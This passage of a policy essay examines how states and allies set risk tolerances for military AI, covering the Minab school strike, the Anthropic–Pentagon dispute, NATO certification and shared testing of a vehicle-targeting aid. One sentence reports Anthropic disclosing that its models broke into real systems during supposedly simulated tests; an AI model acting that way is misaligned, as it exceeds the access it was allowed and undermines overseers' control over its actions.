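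On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, which is known through officials who spoke to American media. Chinese state television relayed their account in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

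According to the officials, the United States had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, also lists staffing cuts as a cause.

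AI's role in this strike remains disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be right, and a human decision would not show that the human had checked anything. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

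Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, operators were relying on a check that the supplier had never agreed to provide. Maven could have passed every test against its stated requirements without anyone noticing this misunderstanding. Validation with real staff might have exposed it, for example if testers had put a few outdated records into an exercise and asked the staff who was supposed to catch them.

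Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares old records with new images could well have caught the football pitch, but operators would also need to know its error rate. If 1% of 13,000 strikes relied on an outdated record, that would be 130 strikes. A program that caught 90% of these would miss 13, and staff who believed it caught them all might stop looking for errors.

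The strike alone cannot show how much risk the United States was willing to accept. Officials who approve a system believing that someone else is checking the data have misjudged the residual risk rather than knowingly accepted a high one. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, so no accepting authority has publicly explained which risks it knew about.

### When a supplier says its model is not ready

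Suppliers also have risk tolerances, and in 2026 Anthropic's conflicted with the Pentagon's. The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. The refusal did not cover the use of Claude in the Iran campaign, in which people were supposed to approve the targets.

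The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but it insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose and said that no company would dictate its operational decisions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. On 1 May the department increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

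Amodei questioned whether there was enough evidence that the models were reliable, while the Pentagon's reply was mostly about who had the authority to decide. Anthropic's later disclosure that its models had broken into real systems during supposedly simulated tests gives his doubts some support. But Anthropic does not know what sensors and safeguards an armed force would put around its model, and neither side published an error rate for a weapon. The Pentagon is right that a developer should not also decide whether its system is accepted for use, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But its promise to stay within the law does not resolve doubts about reliability, because the law of armed conflict sets no minimum accuracy rate.

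OpenAI, by contrast, said its contract tied the use of its models in autonomous weapons to existing law and policy, including the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing. Naming the version matters because the Pentagon has been ordered to rewrite the directive.

In the June memorandum, Trump ruled that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The ban on unannounced changes helps testers, because their results would become obsolete if a supplier altered the model. The ban on disabling a system also creates a risk, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault during a war can warn the government but cannot switch the model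 off without approval.

### Whether public attitudes predict policy

Opinion surveys should predict states' risk tolerances if those tolerances simply reflected citizens' attitudes. The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with 57% willing in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. About 70% thought AI needed regulation.

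Public trust in AI cannot explain the difference between British and American policy. In Britain 42% of respondents were willing to trust AI, and in the United States 41%, yet the British government tells its officials to match their confidence in a system to their reliance on it, while the US government tells its commanders that slowness is the greater danger. Trust and policy are more consistent in Japan, where fewer than a third of respondents were willing to trust AI and the defence guideline is cautious. In China about two thirds were willing, but the government has published no limits to compare with that figure.

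The survey covered AI in general and civilian uses such as health care and recruitment, so it may be a poor guide to attitudes toward AI weapons. Someone who is comfortable with a program sorting job applications may not want one choosing targets, and the reverse is also possible. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment did use a military task, but without published results for each country, it can't be used to compare them. National surveys also leave out the foreign civilians who bear much of the risk.

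### Whether nations have a fixed risk culture

Another possible explanation is culture. On this view, some nations are more cautious than others, and their rules on AI follow from habits that change slowly. If so, a state's position should stay roughly the same from one decade to the next, even through a war or a change of government.

| State and date | In a major war | Party to Additional Protocol I | Rule or reported practice |
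|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | No | No | Senior review and realistic tests for autonomous weapons |
| United States, January 2026 | No | No | Waivable tests, new models within 30 days |
| Britain, 2024 | No | Yes | Evidence matched to reliance, gravest risks sent upwards |
| Japan, 2025 | No | Yes | Legal and technical reviews, no fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Israel, 2023 (reported, denied) | Yes | No | Wide use after a check that found 90% of marks correct |
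| Ukraine, since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Rapid fielding, improvement at the front |

The two American rows are the hardest for this view to explain. The country's culture, treaty obligations and main rivals can hardly have changed much in three years, but a different administration had taken office, and the meaning of "responsible AI" changed with it. In 2022, according to GAO, the Pentagon used the phrase for an approach meant to make AI trustworthy. In 2026, Hegseth tied it to models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Politics explains this shift better than culture does, although commercial models also improved enormously over the same period, which gave any administration more reason to hurry.

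The threat a country faces explains some of the other rows. Both states at war accepted systems quickly, as one would expect when delay means more deaths, and Japan and Britain wrote their cautious rules in peacetime. But the United States adopted its fast policy before the Iran campaign. There are also only two wartime cases, and their systems were quite different. Ukraine's software guides a drone towards a target a soldier has already chosen, while Israel's Lavender reportedly selected people as targets.

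A state's risk tolerance is hard to predict from its legal obligations. Ukraine, Britain and Japan all have the same duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, but Ukraine fields them much faster. The treaty leaves each state free to decide how many tests a review requires.

Some apparent differences in tolerance may reflect local conditions rather than values. Military vehicles are more common near a front line, so ally A's limit keeps 96% of the vehicle aid's marks correct there. Where military vehicles are rarer, ally B's much stricter limit keeps 95% correct. A Ukrainian commander who accepts the looser limit at the front may therefore be demanding about the same share of correct marks as a cautious ally elsewhere.

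Cultural habits may still shape the form of a state's rules for decades, but they do not determine how strict those rules are. British officials seem to prefer judgement to formulas in both workplace safety and military AI, whereas the Pentagon has tables for software safety. The British preference has exceptions, since HSE uses numerical limits when it advises on building near hazardous sites.

The larger obstacle to comparing countries is that armed forces publish their procedures but almost never their error rates. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish a state that measured a 10% error rate and accepted it from one that never measured. More testing would help only the second. If the officers' account is right, Lavender is an example of the first. The outdated records behind the Minab strike look more like the second.

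## What allies and rivals can standardise

Allies who fight together need to know more about each other's AI than outsiders do, because one army's software may put marks on another army's map. A common standard can set what terms mean, how testers run and score tests, when one state accepts another's results, and how much risk everyone will accept. Allies can agree on most of these without having the same risk tolerance.

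| What the standard fixes | For the vehicle aid | Must the allies accept the same risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "False-alarm rate" means the share of civilian vehicles marked as military | No |
| Test methods | How to choose vehicles, and what counts as a false mark | No, if testers report counts and not just a pass |
| Recognition of results | Ally B uses ally A's test records | No |
| Recognition of approvals | Ally B fields whatever ally A has approved | Yes, unless ally A is at least as strict on every error that matters to ally B |
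| Level of acceptable risk | 1%, 0.1% or something between | Yes, or they must settle on a compromise |

*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. Definitions can change a test result. For example, if an AI aid marks a military ambulance as a military vehicle, an ally whose definition includes ambulances would record no error, while an ally whose definition excludes them would record a grave one.

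Test methods can contain a hidden choice about risk, because somebody has to pick the confidence level. If a system makes no false marks on 299 civilian vehicles, testers can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, but with 99% confidence only that it is below about 1.5%. Each ally can apply its own confidence level if the report gives the result as "no false marks on 299 civilian vehicles" instead of just "passed", which leaves every reader with the tester's choice.

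*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) presents certification as a way to make standards trustworthy to governments and businesses across borders. It proposes certifying an organisation's management and its product separately, and extending the international networks that accredit laboratories and certifiers to cover AI. But certifying that a product has met "agreed thresholds" also means agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Allies who disagree about that could accredit each other's laboratories and exchange the records, and each state could then apply its own threshold.

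### Pooling ally A's tests

Ally A has run 299 tests without a failure, which is enough to meet its own limit. Ally B needs 2,995. If ally B can count ally A's tests, it has to run 2,696 more.

Richard and colleagues describe test evidence as tied to the item tested, the conditions, the points sampled and the measures used. Ally B can therefore add ally A's tests to its own only if both allies tested the same version of the model, in conditions that ally B expects to meet, and scored it the same way. Suppose ally A ignores any mark that disappears within three seconds, because its operators do, while ally B counts every mark. A run with no errors by ally A's rules may then contain several by ally B's. Ally B can score the run again without repeating the flight if ally A shares the video and the aid's complete output, but not if it shares only a one-page certificate.

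Ally B must also decide, before seeing ally A's results, whether to count them. Suppose the aid's true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, so ally B should reject it. If ally B counts ally A's tests only when they are clean, and otherwise runs all 2,995 tests itself, the aid's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 6.3%. If ally B could choose among the results of five such allies in the same way, the chance would rise to nearly 16%.

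Honest pooling of test results can produce evidence that no single ally would have paid for. If ten allies each run 299 tests of the same version without a failure, they have 2,990 together, five short of the number ally B requires, even though each wanted only to satisfy a 1% limit. If each ally tested in a different climate, the total supports a limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate averaged over the ten climates, but still only 1% for any one climate.

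### When ally A's aid feeds ally B's strike cell

Suppose ally A's aid now sends its marks to ally B's strike cell, the officers who choose and approve ally B's attacks. Both allies are watching the same valley, so a difference in how common military vehicles are can't explain why their limits differ.

Ally B's limit should govern, because its officers decide whether to attack and its government answers for the result. Under international law, each state is responsible for its own attacks, and a state that knowingly helps another break the law can share responsibility. Coalition practice is similar. In NATO air campaigns, national officers known as red-card holders could keep their country's aircraft out of a strike, even one the allies had planned together.

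Ally B could still use the aid's marks if its analysts caught enough of the false ones. At ally A's limit, the aid makes about ten false marks per 1,000 vehicles, and ally B tolerates about one, so the analysts would have to catch nine in ten. To show this at 95% confidence overall, the aid would have to make no false marks in tests on 368 civilian vehicles, and the analysts would have to catch all of 36 false marks planted among the real ones. This takes far fewer tests than the 2,995 needed to show that the aid alone meets ally B's limit. But it changes what ally B's limit measures, from the aid's errors to the errors that get past the analysts. It also works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the aid's own. Ally B should therefore plant false marks that the aid made in earlier trials, which requires ally A to share its failures as well as its successes.

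The analysts also need to know which marks came from ally A. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* points out that Link 16, NATO's secure standard for sharing battlefield data, carries relatively limited information. If a mark arrives as a plain symbol, with no record of the software or conditions behind it, an officer in ally B's cell may assume it met ally B's limit.

Ally A may also have reason to refuse marks from ally B's stricter aid. Engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring a model to be more certain before it marks anything, which also makes it miss more. If ally B's aid finds only 16 of 20 rocket launchers and ally A's troops are within range of the other four, ally A may reasonably refuse to depend on it. If the valley lies in a third country, whose citizens drive the civilian vehicles, that country can set its own limit as a condition of consenting to the operation.

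### How munitions, aircraft and trains cross borders

NATO has long dealt with a similar problem in ammunition. A shell made in one country may be stored on an ally's ship, where an accident would kill the ally's sailors. NATO's guidance on munitions safety, AOP-15, covers what a safety assessment should examine and record. Related NATO standards describe individual tests. In one, testers fire a bullet into the munition and rate the response on a fixed scale from burning to full detonation. The developing nation shares its evidence, but each nation that wants the munition decides whether it is safe and suitable for its own service, so two navies can agree on a shell's rating and disagree about whether to carry it.

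This division of labour suits the vehicle aid well, except that a test report may describe a version of the learned model that nobody uses any more. A shell's design may stay the same for decades, so its buyer can rely on a ten-year-old report.

Military aviation authorities recognise each other's competence, and this arrangement copes better with change because the recognition belongs to an organisation and doesn't lapse when a manufacturer updates its software. Under a procedure that European authorities developed through the European Defence Agency, one authority answers a standard set of questions about its legal powers, staff and methods, and another evaluates the answers. If satisfied, the second authority can rely on the first one's findings within a stated scope. It remains responsible for its own aircraft and can attach its own conditions. But these authorities work from common airworthiness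 requirements, many of them adapted from civil aviation. AI test centres have no comparable rules for judging each other, so for now they would be relying mostly on each other's reputation.

In European railway engineering, "cross-acceptance" means that once one authority has accepted a product, others can accept it without further assessment. Engineers start from the original safety case, describe the railway where the product will now run, list the differences, and assess the risks those differences create. A signalling computer might need new checks for faster trains or colder winters, but not a whole new assessment. Ally B could treat ally A's approval in the same way and test only what differs, such as its own camera and weather. The method depends on a complete list of differences. Engineers know fairly well what affects a signalling computer, but a learned model may be affected by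 something nobody would think to list, such as the colour of local farm trucks.

Accepting a product without further assessment also requires agreement on the level of risk. French and German railway engineers traditionally set that level by different rules, and in 2015 the European Union adopted common targets for technical failures. If a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, designers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that it happens at most once in a billion operating hours. For failures that endanger only a few people, the target is once in ten million hours. States could each decide what risk to accept while they only exchanged evidence, but they had to agree on numerical targets when they wanted to recognise each other's approvals automatically. They managed this for a rail network they all use in peacetime, and agreeing on the acceptable risk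 of a targeting aid would be much harder.

### NATO's unfinished certification standard

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed its members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life, "including through established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which left each ally free to do its own certifying. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging technologies, said, "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," and proposed test centres where allies could check AI against set protocols.

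In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, and NATO announced that its first task would be a certification standard for responsible AI. Work began in February 2023. NATO (2023) expected to complete the standard by the end of that year and said the standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances".

Almost three years after that deadline, there is no public sign that the board has finished. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, includes a detailed chronology that lists the start of the work but not its completion. McDermid, in *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, describes the certification framework as still in development and finds no overarching standard for checking whether allies reduce bias. In 2026, NATO's research organisation proposed a way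 to assess systems against the six principles, but according to McDermid it leaves gaps in measurement, including how to trade bias reduction against accuracy. The chronology may be incomplete, and NATO may be using a version internally.

Even a finished standard would have governed only how an organisation develops and checks AI. NATO describes it in the board's founding document as a process standard. It would bind NATO's own bodies, whose project leaders assess themselves periodically, while member states could adopt it voluntarily. Ally A could follow every step, record a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and receive its certificate. Ally B would learn from the certificate that ally A had worked carefully, but not whether the aid met ally B's limit.

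NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 put much more weight on testing. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) contrasts its detailed instructions with the brief suggestions of 2021. NATO wanted an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing and evaluating AI, which would use the test centres linked to DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. By then DIANA's network included 182 test centres in 28 countries. NATO also promised a baseline recommendation of best practices in testing and certification. This would belong to the second layer, test methods, where allies can agree without having the same risk tolerance.

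Since then the emphasis has moved towards speed. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. The plan offers allies shared objectives and best practices to help them "accept risk", though NATO's published summary does not specify how much. It also provides for "NATO standards of approval that build trust". Six allies agreed at the same summit to set up a network of test ranges, and in March 2026 the range in Latvia began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, validation and verification for uncrewed systems. In July 2026 the allies announced a marketplace for "NATO-tested" counter-drone equipment. Buyers will need to ask what that phrase covers, because a claim of testing can win trust by itself, as it did with the West Point cadets.

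The allies' policies have meanwhile diverged. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) writes that European governments had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the common principles, and that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind those principles. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* adds that NATO cannot enforce any AI standard, and that its members differ in their ethical views and in the threats they perceive. The European Union is building its own defence AI system, with more emphasis on control over technology. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* presents competition between NATO and the EU as less of a concern than "unmanaged decoupling", in which their systems gradually stop working together without anyone deciding that they should.

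Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, suggests starting where the allies disagree least, with logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data, and leaving lethal targeting for later. This is sensible for logistics. Surveillance is harder to separate from targeting, because the vehicle aid itself processes surveillance video. Its marks could be used to choose the next road to film in the morning and passed to a strike cell in the afternoon. An agreement on "surveillance AI" would have to account for how the output is used, or the allies would settle the question of lethal targeting without noticing.

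### Testing in each other's facilities

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, identified several obstacles that older alliance weapons did not pose to the same degree. Some coalition members have no AI of their own, and those that do may be unwilling to share the sensitive data needed to build and run it. AI also speeds up combat, which leaves governments less time for the negotiation that alliances depend on, and leaders may lack confidence in systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. Lin-Greenberg recommends that allies negotiate agreements and standards in advance. The shortage of time is a strong argument for this. If one ally's AI marks a launcher as a target and the launcher leaves five minutes later, the two governments won't have time to discuss false-alarm rates.

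Many of the legal arrangements for shared testing already exist. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists American test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, and a joint programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Under these agreements, countries can use each other's test facilities and pay per use, and the Pentagon can post staff abroad for joint projects. Stanley-Lockman proposes extending these arrangements to AI as "testing-as-a-service". A purpose-built joint facility might be technically better, but governments would first have to agree on who would pay for it and control it. An older American programme that tests allies' equipment led to purchases in 280 projects over about forty years, so such testing can influence what armed forces buy.

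Testing abroad can also produce better evidence than testing at home. Stanley-Lockman argues that a system which performs predictably in an unfamiliar test environment has shown allies that it can work outside its own country's procedures. Developers may unintentionally tune a model to the range they use every month. Testing a system from a warm country on a Finnish range in January would expose it to conditions its developers never arranged, and the Finnish testers would have no stake in the result unless Finland hoped to sell a rival product.

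### What rivals have agreed

Rivals will not send each other their test records, so they have little use for an agreement to recognise each other's test results. They can still benefit from common terms and methods. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and rules of behaviour for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Each side wanted to avoid a collision that the other might take for an attack. A drone that strays because of a software fault could also be mistaken for an attack.

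Private experts wrote the most detailed text on AI testing to involve Chinese participants. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 practices in December 2024, after nearly two years of academic talks. Governments have produced broader statements, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 during the first international summit on responsible military AI (REAIM). The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

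| Text | Who joined | What it provides on testing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 model practices, 2024 | Individual experts, but no government | Realistic conditions, real operators, attacks by "red teams", and new tests before each move to a different environment | How rare an error must be, and who checks |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States and Britain but not China or Russia | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life | What counts as rigorous, and how anyone would know |
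| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine but not the United States or China | Risk assessment and robust testing | Error limits, amounts of testing, and any duty to disclose results |

Support from the major powers shrank over the three summits. The United States and China endorsed the general call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a more specific Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Kliman writes that Washington has since moved away from the blueprint too. The Hague summit also produced an expert commission, which published its strategic guidance in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) a few months before the meeting in Spain, but its recommendations did not bring the United States and China back.

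The 22 practices are more useful than the governments' texts because testers could follow many of them immediately. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, the full list, includes checking whether operators can supervise a system under operational conditions and taking special care with systems that keep learning after deployment. For generative AI in weapon control or critical decision aids, errors must stay within "negligible limits", which testers have to specify and assess, but the experts gave no figure. American engineers would also need a definition of "negligible", because the Pentagon's safety standard uses it to describe how little harm an accident does, whereas the experts seem to mean how rarely a system errs.

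The experts want states to consider publishing the criteria they use to decide how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident would be. National tolerances are hard to compare without those criteria. If Washington and Beijing both published them, outsiders could compare the rules, though still not the error rates. The experts also recommend the precautionary principle, under which states would respond to new systems with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience. Thirteen months after they agreed on this, Pete Hegseth told American commanders nearly the opposite in his strategy of January 2026. The American experts' agreement was therefore a poor guide to American policy, and the Chinese experts' agreement may be no better a guide to Beijing's.

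Rivals can occasionally agree on a level of risk as well. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need an error rate, because neither was willing to delegate that decision at all. Ruling out delegation of a single decision is easier to state than a 0.1% error limit for a targeting aid. They agreed on no way to check compliance, but each side had its own reasons to keep humans in control whatever the other did.

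### Secret data, closed models and frequent updates

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to shared testing. Ally A's test videos show what its cameras can see and where its drones fly, so it may refuse to share them even with a close ally. Ally B could instead bring its own sealed set of videos to ally A's laboratory and take home only the scores. Neither would have to hand over its model or videos, and staff from both could watch the test. Ally B would have to bring new videos each time, because ally A's developers could adjust the model to any they had seen. Ally B also wouldn't see the training data, so it would discover a fault there only if its videos happened to expose it.

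Proprietary software lets suppliers, as well as governments, block the sharing of data and test results. ECFR gives the example of a French radar that may be unable to exchange raw sensor data with an Israeli command system because different companies built them. A supplier may also refuse to let a foreign government record a model's complete output, or forbid customers to publish test results. Governments have the most leverage before they sign the contract, when they could require suppliers to admit allied testers and deliver results in a common format. An ally that buys an American model would also need its own version of President Trump's ban on unannounced changes, or it might learn of a change only from its operators.

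Frequent updates are the hardest obstacle, because they can outpace the testers. If ally A replaces its model every 30 days, ally B would have to test about 90 independent vehicles a day to finish its 2,696 before the next version arrives. The allies could freeze one version for coalition use while ally A adopts newer ones at home. Coalition forces would then use an older and perhaps weaker model, and crews who train on the new version would have to remember the old one's mistakes. Alternatively, ally B could recognise ally A's test organisation, as aviation authorities recognise each other's, and accept each update that passes a fixed set of checks. That works only if ally A's organisation has the authority to delay a release when a check fails. If ally A were the United States, ally B would also want to know whether the Pentagon's waiver board could waive those checks.

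### The strictest limit, the lowest, or each state's own

If allies want a single limit for the vehicle aid, they could adopt ally B's, the strictest. Civilians would face fewer false marks, and any member could use any other's output. But ally A would need ten times as many clean tests, which at 100 vehicles a day would take thirty days instead of three. Ally A might also have to accept more missed launchers. A state under attack would probably ignore the limit or leave the arrangement. Because NATO decides by consensus, such a state could also block the limit from being adopted.

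Ally A's limit would be easier for everyone to agree to, and ally B could keep its stricter rule at home, as states often do when they treat a common standard as a minimum. But the minimum can become the normal level without anyone having argued for it. Once the aid is labelled "meets the alliance standard", a supplier can advertise that, and an official in ally B who demands another 2,696 tests has to explain why the alliance's judgement isn't good enough.

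Under disclosed national limits, each ally keeps its own error limit and tells the others what it is. Every mark on the shared map carries a short record of the model version, the tested conditions and the counts, and the receiving state decides what to do with it. Alliances already handle munitions and red cards this way, and allies don't have to agree on the value of a foreign civilian's life. Governments will still dislike it, because a minister who announces a limit of 1% admits in advance that some civilian vehicles will be wrongly marked. Disclosure might also help an enemy, although an error limit alone reveals much less than a list of the vehicles that fool the aid. Allies could reduce both problems by exchanging the numbers in confidence, but this would leave the public and the people under the drones uninformed.

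Disclosure is also not enough when one ally's system endangers another's crews. If ally A's automated air defence battery covers airspace that ally B's pilots fly through, ally B cannot protect them by declining to use the battery's output. A British crew in 2003 had no say in how an American Patriot battery classified their Tornado. In shared airspace the allies need a single limit on attacks against friendly aircraft, and the states whose crews are exposed have the best claim to set it. If the battery's owner will not meet that limit, those states can ask it to switch off automatic fire while their aircraft are in range, or keep their aircraft away.
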